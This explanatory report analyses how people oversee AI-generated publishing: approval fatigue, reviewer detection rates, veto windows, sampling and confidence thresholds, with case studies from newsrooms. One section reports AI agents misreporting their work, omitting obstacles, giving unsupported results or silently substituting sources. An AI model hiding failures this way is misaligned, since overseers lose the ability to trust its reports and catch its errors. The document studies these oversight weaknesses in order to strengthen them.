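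A small change in the software can change the category. If "no" prompts the AI to write another draft, the editor's answer affects which page customers eventually see, so it is a real query. An editor who can keep refusing drafts indefinitely is therefore formally in an involved interaction with the AI. In practice, an editor who keeps refusing without giving a reason is mostly relying on chance to get a better draft.

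Letting editors only approve or reject a draft does have one advantage. Correcting a draft requires someone who can do the task about as well as the AI, whereas Chiodo and colleagues point out that stopping it only requires someone who can recognise an error. An editor who couldn't write a safety leaflet for a camping stove might still see that a warning is missing. But they warn that people in this passive role are especially likely to tire, to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias), and to lack the courage to stop the process. An editor who could change "waterproof" to "showerproof" would do so, but some will let the word through if the only way to remove it is to reject the whole page an hour before a sale starts.

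### Whether an approver is an overseer

Baum and Laux reserve oversight for people outside the process, so they do not consider someone an overseer just for being a required approver. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor a running process and intervene in it to reduce its risks substantially. They also argue for separating the roles on practical grounds, since people who must act for the process to run know it well but may lose the critical distance needed to judge it and can face conflicts of interest.

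The best objection is that refusing approval is itself an intervention. An editor who rejects the raincoat page because of the word "waterproof" prevents a defective output, as Baum and Laux ask of an overseer, and does so before any customer reads the page. Being a necessary step in the process does not take away the editor's judgment. A bonus for clearing pages quickly might take it away, and so might relying on the AI for everything they know about the coat, but both can also affect people outside the process. A manager who chose the AI system and now watches its output on a dashboard may well be less independent than an editor with no stake in the system.

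Baum and Laux could accept much of this objection, since they recognise that the approver is sometimes the only plausible overseer. But part of their argument still holds, because an editor who judges one page at a time is badly placed to notice that the AI gets the same supplier's coats wrong every week, or that their own reviews now take ten seconds a page. In Baum and Laux's scheme, an overseer can intervene in the approver's work as well as the AI's. When the approver must also be the overseer, they recommend that someone independent look for patterns across many decisions.

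That person would not need to read every page. Mitchell and colleagues suggest warning signs, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They admit that collecting this data is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse it to judge performance.

### How many errors reviewers catch

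Approval rates are easy to collect but are a poor measure of how carefully reviewers read. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows*, a post from January 2026, gives the rates for several AI agents that maintain documentation. The agents propose changes, which take effect only when someone merges them. Reviewers merged 57 of 59 changes from an agent that updates the documentation daily, 10 of 10 from one that maintains the glossary and 88 of 103 from one that cuts unnecessary words. They merged only 9 of 21 from an agent that tests the documentation as a newcomer would, and 2 of 5 from one that maintains slides.

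The spread suggests that reviewers were not accepting everything, and GitHub explains that the newcomer agent's ideas were sometimes too ambitious to carry out at once. But 57 out of 59 could mean that the agent was excellent or that the reviewers were inattentive. GitHub also says that people or other agents could do the review, so some merges may have involved no human judgment.

PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with them adequately. This happened even though the doctors were experts working in their own field and more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong.

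People aren't much better at checking human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which scientific peer reviewers read papers containing deliberate errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. AI increases the amount of text that needs checking, and polish is a weaker sign of accuracy in AI text than in human text.

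Reviewers do far better in some conditions. The survey *For the record*, which covers AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably partly because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas an invented fact usually fits. Omissions are particularly hard to find, according to the survey, because the reviewer has to recognise that something is absent.

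The reviewer's experience may matter too. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of six doctors removed the false entry, and the least experienced doctor left it in. This was only one error, but a doctor who knew the case could recognise it.

### Approval fatigue

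People may read less carefully as approvals mount up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's August 2026 article puts the figure at 97%. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the percentages alone do not prove carelessness.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more.

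Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Most people also find a product page easier to understand than a computer command. Even so, 13.6% is very low for an obvious danger, and an editor reading hundreds of similar pages has at least as much reason to stop paying attention.

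Tired reviewers can become more suspicious instead of more lenient. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judged whether news texts were real or fake, and after about 30 texts they became less accurate and answered "fake" more often. Both answers took the same effort, which probably explains why they didn't become more lenient. In most approval queues, approving takes one click and rejecting creates work, so tired editors are unlikely to lean towards rejection.

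People do not always approve AI drafts when they can easily refuse them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York, who could write their own replies to patients instead, used AI drafts only 19.4% of the time. This figure needs careful interpretation because the system also drafted replies to the many messages that nobody answered.

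### Reviewing from the agent's own summary

On long tasks, reviewers may rely on the agent's account of what it did, which can be incomplete. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models more often failed, in two tests, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results or by substituting another source for one they could not open.

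At the shop, an agent that couldn't open the raincoat's data sheet might write the new page from the old one and report only that the page is ready. The editor would have no reason to suspect that the agent hadn't read the data sheet. It would be safer if the software itself recorded which files the agent opened and showed the list beside the draft.

A fuller record does not guarantee a better review, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. When shown a long display of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A manager could therefore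 mistake reviewers' speed and confidence for accuracy.

### Two failures in print

On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer guide that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer for King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers, had used AI to produce the list and had not checked it.

In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said that nobody there had reviewed the guide either. The paper had not normally reviewed inserts from King Features, because it assumed that the supplier had an editorial process. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* adds that the circulation department bought the guide to save money, and that the owner's chief executive, Melissa Bell, listed her own quick approval of the deal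 among five human mistakes. King Features said that it banned its writers from using AI and that the guide's writer had not disclosed using it. Its chief executive declined to comment, and it is unclear whether any editor there read the list.

Several people therefore had to act before the guide could reach readers, but none of those at the newspaper had the job of judging its contents. Bell approved the purchase but not the pages. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes her apology: "people made choices to allow this to happen." The paper now requires its standards team and newsroom editors to review licensed content.

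The second failure happened at Ars Technica, a technology news site that knew the risks well. On 13 February 2026 it published an article about an AI agent that had attacked a software engineer in a blog post. The article quoted the engineer as saying things he had never said. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), which replaced the article two days later, said that an AI tool had generated the quotations and that publishing them had broken the site's written policy.

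The reporter said he had been ill with a fever and was trying out an AI tool meant to extract exact quotations, according to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. He accepted responsibility for failing to verify the text. The editor's note does not record who else read the article before publication or what they checked, so it is unclear whether an editor missed the error or was never asked to look for it. The article was agent-assisted, since a person wrote it, but the AI produced the quotations, and only a human check could have stopped them.

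That check would have taken a few minutes. As the website Aftermath noted, the article linked to the engineer's own blog, and the invented quotations did not appear there. A search of any library catalogue would have exposed the invented summer books. Ordinary editing is no substitute for looking things up. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up.

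These two cases became public. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) gives some idea of how common such errors are. Its researchers used detection software to identify AI-generated articles in US newspapers, then checked by hand 100 of them and 100 that the software had classed as human-written. They found at least one invented claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. It is not known what review, if any, each article received before publication.

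### A thousand pages a day

The shop rewrites 1,000 pages a day. If an editor needs three minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 50 hours a day, which is more than six people doing nothing else for eight hours. Suppose that 2% of the pages are wrong and that editors catch 70% of the errors. Of the 20 wrong pages, they stop 14 and publish 6. All three rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the last is generous compared with most of the experiments. Lower detection rates, borrowed from those experiments, change the result considerably:

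| Share of errors caught | Wrong pages stopped | Wrong pages published |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (assumed) | 14 | 6 |
| 30% (roughly the doctors and peer reviewers) | 6 | 14 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | About 3 | About 17 |

The shop's editors also have a duller task than the doctors did. With 2% of pages wrong, an editor reviewing 160 pages in a day would come across about three bad ones, and may well start to expect none.

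Three minutes is not much time either. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, the shop would need 75 hours of editing a day. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

If the shop hires only one editor, the backlog grows by 840 pages on the first day. The editor could clear the whole queue by spending 29 seconds on each page, and a manager looking only at the approval figures would see a great improvement. Time can be just as short in newsrooms. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a reporter on a business news site who produces more than 50 stories a day. Over eight hours, that leaves less than ten minutes for each story, including any checking.

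### What improves review

Checking the source makes the biggest measured difference to how well reviewers catch errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers, running on one of Anthropic's models, on drafts that each contained one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period or company, or one with two digits swapped. Reviewers who could not consult the source caught none of the errors. Those allowed one lookup caught 32%, those allowed three caught 48%, and those allowed nine caught 100%. People might be better than AI at sensing that a figure is odd, but they can't tell that two digits have been swapped just by reading a well-written sentence.

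Checking every claim would take the shop 450 hours a day if each raincoat page contained nine claims and each lookup took three minutes, as that experiment assumed. Editors could instead check only the claims most likely to cause harm. Choosing which claims to check helped the AI reviewers, whose single lookup found the incorrect figure 32% of the time, compared with the 15% expected from a random lookup.

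It may also help to read the source before the draft. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view first so they don't anchor on the AI's. An editor could read the data sheet and write down "showerproof, 300 grams, ages 4 to 10" before opening the page. *Counting the Bandages* measured the number of lookups but not their order, so this advice rests mainly on what psychologists know about anchoring. The closest measured effect is from Tao and colleagues' experiment, where students who had to write down a reason accepted fewer of the AI's bad suggestions.

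Training reviewers helps only a little. In the trial with 522 peer reviewers, short training packages brought modest improvements, and a meta-analysis also cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found that measures aimed at reviewers improved review quality by just 0.20 standard deviations. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. This is sensible because people tire, but the researchers do not measure how many more errors editors would catch.

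They also suggest planting known errors in the queue to see whether reviewers find them. The shop could then replace the assumed 70% with its own measured rate, provided the software keeps a planted page from going live when an editor approves it. One week's test would give only a rough estimate. If editors caught 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%.

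AI can also check the AI's work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. Different AI models tended to catch different errors, so combining several was a good strategy. The test did not count false alarms, which matter when most pages are correct. If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of the shop's 980 good pages, editors would have to handle 49 false alarms every day.

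Such a checker helps editors decide where to spend their time if it runs before human review. Anthropic went further and replaced most individual approvals with the automated check, although it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the shop did the same, editors could at most watch as every page that passed the check went live without their approval.

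## Human-on-the-loop: the AI publishes and a person can stop it

If the outdoor shop publishes every page unless an editor objects, it no longer needs six editors to keep up with 1,000 pages a day. One editor can oversee them all, and publishing continues when that editor is away. The shop saves editors' time only by letting customers see pages that nobody at the shop has read. Whether this is acceptable depends on how well the shop can direct the editor to bad pages and how much the editor can fix once a page is live.

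### Veto windows, alerts and withdrawal

The editor can watch in two ways. With a veto window, the software notifies the editor of each page and publishes it after a set time, say 30 minutes, unless the editor stops it. With a live watch, the software publishes the page immediately, and the editor sees it no sooner than customers do.

Lengthening the veto window does little by itself. Over an eight-hour day the shop produces 125 pages an hour, and an editor who needs three minutes per page can read 20 an hour. The other 105 go out unread whether the window lasts 30 minutes or three hours. A longer window helps if something other than the editor's own reading flags suspect pages, because the editor then has more time to act on the warning.

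The software can alert the editor when a page contains the word "waterproof" but the data sheet does not, when a price falls by 90% overnight, or when five customers return the same coat in a day. Checks on wording and price can run within the veto window, but returns only start days after customers have read the page. Some systems also escalate a doubtful page, holding it until a person approves it. The editor is then in the loop for that page and on the loop for the rest.

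Withdrawing a page protects customers who have not yet read it. The software has to replace the page, usually with the old version, and remove any copies on marketplaces. People who have already read the page need a correction, which reaches them only if the shop knows who they are. The shop can write to everyone who bought the raincoat, but not to someone who only read the page and recommended the coat to a friend. Some content can't be withdrawn. A newsletter, for example, stays in the reader's inbox, so an editor who wants a veto needs time to use it before the newsletter goes out.

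### A post that 50,000 people have seen

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop work by when the person can step in. In synchronous oversight, the person watches in real time and can intervene before an output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, the person reviews the system's work daily or weekly, and their changes affect later outputs. In anticipatory oversight, the person sets limits beforehand and revises them after seeing how the system behaves.

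Suppose the shop's AI also writes social media posts, and one of them claims that a camping stove is safe to use inside a tent. The post gets 500 views a minute. An editor withdraws it after 100 minutes, when it has had 50,000 views.

This withdrawal doesn't fit neatly into any of the timings. It came too late to be synchronous, because the post had already taken effect. But asynchronous oversight is supposed to change the system's future behaviour, and deleting one post doesn't affect what the AI writes next. It is probably best to treat each showing of the post as a separate output, so that the editor was too late for the first 50,000 and in time for the rest. The shop can then measure what share of the views the editor prevented, which is a sixth if the post would have reached 60,000 people in all and nine tenths if it would have reached 500,000.

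A ten-minute veto window would have protected everyone if the editor had read the post in time. A weekly review would have protected none of the 50,000, though it might have led to a rule against posts about stoves in tents. That rule would have prevented the post if somebody had thought of it beforehand. Other limits work even when nobody foresees the particular error. For example, the software could show each new post to only 1,000 people for the first hour, which would keep the damage small and give the editor time to read it.

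Baum and Laux use emergency braking to show why anticipatory limits matter. A car brakes too fast for the driver to correct it, but the driver may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. They suggest that anticipatory oversight may still work for AI agents that act too quickly, or on too large a scale, for anyone to correct them as they go. That is plausible for dangers people can describe in advance, and for limits on speed and audience. It helps less with a new kind of mistake, which somebody still has to notice.

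### Checking 60 pages out of 1,000

An editor who spends three hours a day checking can read 60 pages. If the software picks those pages at random, the chance of finding a fault depends mainly on how many pages the fault affects.

Suppose a change to the AI's instructions makes it give the wrong sizes on 5% of the day's pages. Each page the editor opens has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 60 are correct and the editor misses the fault is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The editor is very unlikely to miss it two days running. If three of the 60 pages have the wrong sizes, about 50 of the day's 1,000 probably do, and the editor should have the software search for the others.

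Suppose that the AI makes a dangerous mistake on one page a day. The chance that this page is among the 60 is 6%, so the editor takes an average of 1/0.06, or about 17 days, to find the first one. By then the shop has published 16 others that the editor has not seen. There is about a 16% chance that the editor will not open any of these pages in a month.

These figures assume that the editor recognises every error on the pages they read. The experiments on reviewers suggest that this is far too optimistic, and lower detection rates make sampling much weaker:

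| Share of errors the editor recognises | Chance of missing a fault on 5% of pages in one day | Average time to find a fault on one page a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 17 days |
| 70% | 12% | 24 days |
| 30% | 40% | 56 days |

The shop can improve on random selection if it knows where errors would do the most harm. If 100 of the day's 1,000 pages describe safety equipment, the editor could read 40 of those and 20 of the other 900. An editor who recognised every error would take 2.5 days on average to find a fault that appears on one safety page a day, but 45 days if it appears on one of the other pages instead. This split makes sense if errors about safety equipment matter more. Reading some ordinary pages is still worthwhile because the shop may be wrong about which errors are most harmful.

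### Confidence thresholds

The shop could also have the AI help choose which pages the editor reads. The AI, or a separate program, scores each page on how likely it is to be correct, and the shop sets a threshold, say 0.9. Pages that reach it go live, and the others wait for the editor. Raising the threshold sends more pages to the editor and lets fewer errors through, as long as the wrong pages tend to get low scores.

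The scores are most useful if they are calibrated, which means that about 98% of the pages scored 0.98 are correct. Even with perfect calibration, if 900 pages pass with an average score of 0.99, about nine of them are wrong. The editor can't use the scores to find those nine, because the correct pages have similar scores.

The threshold can't catch errors that the AI scores with high confidence. Suppose the AI takes "water-resistant coating" to mean "waterproof". It will make the same mistake on every coat described that way, and may score each of those pages at 0.99, because the misunderstanding behind the claim also affects the score. To catch these errors, the shop would have to hold nearly every page. Meanwhile, the editor reviews the low-scoring pages, fixes some errors, and may conclude that the system is working well.

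To catch confident mistakes, the shop needs a check that is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the AI. It could use a simple rule that checks the word "waterproof" against the data sheet, or an AI model from another company. The editor should also read a random sample of the high-scoring pages, even though they seem to need it least.

*AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a threshold used at Moj Kraj, a Croatian project that covers more than 124 localities. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, scores drafts on factors that include neutrality, and only 20 to 30 of about 100 drafts a day pass. Neutrality is a poor guide to accuracy, though, because a draft can describe an invented council decision in neutral language.

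### What watching asks of a person

Even with good alerts and samples, somebody has to stay attentive while most pages are fine, which is difficult. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft, draws on earlier experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The shop's editor may also go hours without seeing a bad page, although reading is more varied than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly.

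Bainbridge's central irony is that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more crucial the human operator may become. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to deal with the unusual cases, which take more skill, but the operators now get less practice. Another irony is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

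People who have been watching an automatic system do badly when they have to take over, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris tested this with a computer system that automated a navigation task. When the system failed, people with a poorer understanding of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Their understanding was most likely poorer because they had switched from doing the task to watching it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate arrangements, in which the person keeps part of the task, to keep operators involved. At the shop, the editor might choose the main selling point of each new product and leave the rest of the page to the AI.

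Publishing avoids part of this problem because an editor rarely has to take over in a hurry. Unlike a pilot, who has to keep flying the aircraft, an editor can usually pause the AI and leave the old pages up. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. The shop could set the software to stop publishing whenever complaints pass a set level, without waiting for the editor to notice. Pausing would do much more harm at a service that translates emergency broadcasts.

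The editor also needs to know what normal output looks like. A single page that calls a coat waterproof gives no cause for suspicion, but a rise from 120 such pages last week to 300 this week might. The editor will only notice that rise on a display of weekly totals. Long experience of the AI's output can also distort the editor's sense of what is normal. Baum and Laux give the example of a doctor who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually adopts the system's way of judging which patients are in danger. An editor who has read 10,000 of the AI's pages could similarly stop noticing its recurring faults.

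Automatic correction can hide a growing problem. Bainbridge described control systems that compensate for a fault until it is too large to control, and argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". If the shop's software sends bad drafts back to the AI until one passes, the editor sees only the successful drafts and can't tell whether the AI needs more attempts every week. The software should display the number of attempts. Bainbridge also asked who notices when an alarm stops working. The shop could test its alerts every morning with a faulty page that never goes live.

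None of this helps unless the editor has the authority to stop the AI. If the AI has given the wrong sizes on 50 pages, correcting the three in the sample leaves 47 wrong pages online and doesn't prevent the same error tomorrow. The editor must be able to halt all publication without asking a manager, even on the morning of a sale. Bainbridge mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control. An editor whose managers count published pages may have the opposite problem and feel that stopping the AI is too risky.

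### Whether overseeing AI wears people down

Bainbridge's operators lost their skills because the machine did the work. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that AI agents have a similar effect on the people who supervise them, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and drafts faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on quick impressions, and approval fatigue makes this worse. The less often they look for evidence and consider alternatives themselves, the weaker those habits become, and the less likely they are to notice when the agent is wrong. A better agent can add to the problem because people get less practice when it needs correcting less often.

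Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review", and experts relied too much on AI when a task was slightly outside their field. People who learn a job with AI may never learn enough to judge its work. The paper also cites Kosmyna and colleagues' disputed study of brain activity in people writing essays.

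Randomised trials such as those by Liu and colleagues give fairly good evidence that relying on AI can weaken skills. But most of this research is about people who use AI to do their own work. Much less of it is about people whose main job is to watch an AI, so the claim that overseeing AI itself weakens skills is still largely an inference.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make the AI worse. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions. If they treat approval as a sign of success, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident text that discourages checking. With a human on the loop, this can happen even without approvals, if the shop trains its AI on pages that nobody withdrew and so includes the errors the editor missed as examples of good work.

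They suggest that companies developing agents could slow people down at important moments, for instance by asking "what evidence would change your mind?" or by offering several options instead of one recommendation. They also suggest that organisations using agents could have overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, divide long watches between several people, drop targets that reward volume, and make sure that the overseer does not benefit when the AI's output passes.

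The developers' measures work better when an editor approves each page than when the editor only watches, because an editor who lets a page go live by default never has to answer a question about it. The employers' measures work for both. Mitchell and colleagues point out that some remedies, such as breaks, rotation and audits, still work when the overseer's judgment is failing.

Their suggestion of planting known errors is harder to apply when the AI publishes by default, because the software has to hold back the planted pages. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. The shop can reduce that risk by telling editors that it plants errors and revealing each one afterwards.

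Mitchell and colleagues respond to several opposing views, including that the effects on the mind are modest and that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The distinction is reasonable, but the paper also relies on users' own accounts of losing focus, which are weak evidence of lasting harm.

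Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help but, unlike others, don't expect them to solve the problem. They argue that people rarely study explanations closely, that the explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can fully prevent fatigue. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that a clearer interface did little to improve accuracy, which gives their argument some support.

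Mitchell and colleagues are less convincing when they dispute that better AI will make human oversight obsolete. They argue that training on users' preferences cannot replace oversight, because people prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when such answers make them less sceptical. That is a good reason to keep checking the AI's work, but people don't have to do all the checking. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, an automated check did far better than the human testers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks as a supplement to human review, but on tasks like that one, it may make more sense to use the automated check as the main check and have people supplement it.

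### Eight tutors and an AI assistant

Few studies have followed overseers for months. In one that did, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues observed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, October 2026). Besides teaching and marking, the tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with their exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, gave the tutors four questionnaires and ran workshops after six and twelve weeks.

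The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, too many for anyone to follow live. Faas and colleagues call the tutors' work asynchronous on-the-loop oversight. By this report's test, it was closer to human-out-of-the-loop, because the tutors read conversations after the students had received the answers and, for most of the study, could not correct them.

At the first workshop, the tutors generally found the workload manageable and liked the freedom to choose how to do the work. But they called it "boring" and "tiring", and said they didn't know whether it helped. One objected that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

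In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations by features such as length, save them for later, and share them with other tutors. They also received comments on their feedback and could send messages to students. Finally, the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' comments, mainly asking for short explanations and hints that gave less away.

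Tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing feature, which one said created "a sense of community". Seven of the eight rated their mastery (how well they understood the job and its effects) higher than before, and the eighth rated it the same. However, all but one rated their connection with other people the same or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing made the tutors more aware of how little contact the work involved. These ratings are only suggestive, because just eight people took part and they used the new interface for only about three weeks.

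The tutors still doubted that their interventions mattered. At the last workshop, one asked whether anyone would use their reviews to improve the assistant. The doubt was reasonable, since the lecturer had wanted to check the tutors' comments before they affected students, and the comments changed the assistant only once in three months. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make overseers feel that their work matters if it has no visible effect.

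The tutors also gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can help people discuss a standard, but someone in charge has to set it. To avoid both problems, the shop should write down what counts as an error and tell the editor whether the AI stopped making each mistake they reported. An editor who reports "waterproof" on Monday and sees it again on Thursday may not bother to report it again.

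The study offers only limited support for Mitchell and colleagues' argument, because it recorded how the tutors felt about the work and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught. It suggests that overseers can lose motivation but doesn't show that they lose ability.

### Corrections at Bloomberg and Redazione Zero

Bloomberg, the financial news company, began putting AI-written summaries at the top of most of its stories in early 2025. Price (2025), quoting a *New York Times* report, says Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of them by the end of March. One article correctly said that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader tariff action. Bloomberg also took down a summary that wrongly said a steelworkers' union opposed a mill owner's plans (The Washington Times, 2025).

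Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards, but it also said that it publishes thousands of articles a day. If 1,000 of them had summaries, a 1% failure rate would produce ten substandard summaries a day, or three dozen in less than four days. Bloomberg may have made so few corrections in three months because journalists removed most of the bad summaries before publication, because many of the faults were too small to correct, or because nobody noticed them. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

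Bloomberg also said that journalists had "full control over whether a summary appears", both before and after publication. Darcy (2025) reports that this claim caught the attention of reporters in Bloomberg's own newsroom. A reporter would be well placed to spot a mistake in a summary of their own article, but may move on to the next story and never read the summary. Unless someone is assigned to check the summaries, those that appear by default are human-out-of-the-loop, even though journalists can remove them.

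Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, describes newer publishers in four countries that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check the news. At one Italian site, Redazione Zero, separate AI verifiers can block an article, but the publisher, Emilio Salmeri, does not review each article before publication. Abu-Fadel reports that the site has published four corrections, including one that involved a misinterpreted fact-check. The four corrections don't give an error rate without the total number of articles, and a low number could also mean that few people are looking for errors.

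Readers of Redazione Zero can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri makes the final decision on corrections and withdrawals. Many people will probably have read the article by then. Salmeri is on the loop if he checks articles as they appear. If he waits for complaints, he can still withdraw an article, but he relies on readers to notice the problems.

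## Human-out-of-the-loop: no person watches individual items

If the outdoor shop moves the editor who watches new pages to another job, customers will notice no difference that day. The AI still publishes 1,000 pages, and most of them are right. But the shop is now in human-out-of-the-loop mode, because nobody there has the job of finding the wrong ones. People are still involved with the pages in other ways.

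### What people still do

Somebody at the shop decided that AI would write product pages but not recall notices. Somebody wrote the instructions, banned claims such as "safest on the market", and limited which data the AI can use. Programmers built checks that hold back a page if its price or weight differs from the data sheet.

After publication, an analyst might read 200 random pages a month to estimate the error rate, or compare returns with last year's. If a parent complains that their child got wet in a raincoat described as waterproof, customer service replies and passes the complaint to someone who can correct the page. A manager can shut the whole system down.

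None of these measures has a person check a particular page before its first readers see it. If an audit finds errors on 2% of pages, the shop knows that it publishes about 20 bad pages a day, but not which ones. The off switch is useless over a holiday weekend if nothing prompts anyone to use it, so the shop needs to decide who is responsible for it and which figures should make them use it.

Baum and Laux describe three layers of oversight: monitoring individual decisions, looking for patterns across many decisions, and checking that the organisation follows its legal and internal rules. Publishing with humans out of the loop removes the first layer but can keep the other two.

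### Where "on" ends and "out" begins

Writers disagree about whether those remaining layers still count as being on the loop. Chiodo and colleagues give the strictest definition of "out", which requires that the machine never consults a person and that people cannot intervene in its operation. They count uninvited interventions as consultations, and pressing an emergency stop as one of the answers a person can give, so the shop's off switch disqualifies it. Like Singapore's definition, this one excludes almost every online publisher. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the term more loosely, for systems that run without direct human intervention.

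Baum and Laux define no "out" mode. They count periodic audits and revisable limits as being on the loop, so much of what others call "out" is "on" for them. The shop's list of banned claims counts as "on" if somebody updates it after each audit, but it would just be part of the design if it could never change.

"Out" is commonly used far more broadly. Wulf and colleagues apply it to any system that completes its work without requiring human intervention, supervision or approval. Their example is Microsoft software that detects unusual vibration in a machine, creates a repair order, books a technician and orders the parts. The label applies even though the owner can presumably switch the software off.

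| Arrangement | Chiodo and colleagues (strict) | Baum and Laux | Wulf and colleagues | The sorting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An editor watches new pages and can withdraw them | On | On | On | On |
| Nobody watches, but staff audit totals, revise the rules and can switch the AI off | Not out | On | Out | Out |
| Nobody watches, and nobody can change or stop the AI | Out | No label | Out | Out |

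The sorting test agrees with common usage because most unattended publishing falls in the middle row, where readers are no better protected from a bad page than in the bottom row. Sampling makes the boundary less clear. An editor who checks 60 of the day's 1,000 pages to take down bad ones is on the loop, even though 940 go unread, while an analyst who reads 60 to estimate the error rate is auditing. The difference is whether the reviewer's job includes fixing problems soon enough to help people still arriving at the page.

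Under this usage, an organization with strict limits, good checks and a monthly audit gets the same label as one that connected an AI to its website and left it unattended. Baum and Laux's scheme distinguishes between the two, but the sorting test doesn't, so anyone who hears that a system is "out of the loop" still has to ask what oversight it does have.

### Whether the reader is the overseer

Chatbot answers and the AI summaries at the top of search results reach users without anyone reviewing them first. Staff at the AI company train the model, test it and investigate complaints, but nobody has the job of reading each answer. Each answer goes to one person or, for a popular search, perhaps thousands.

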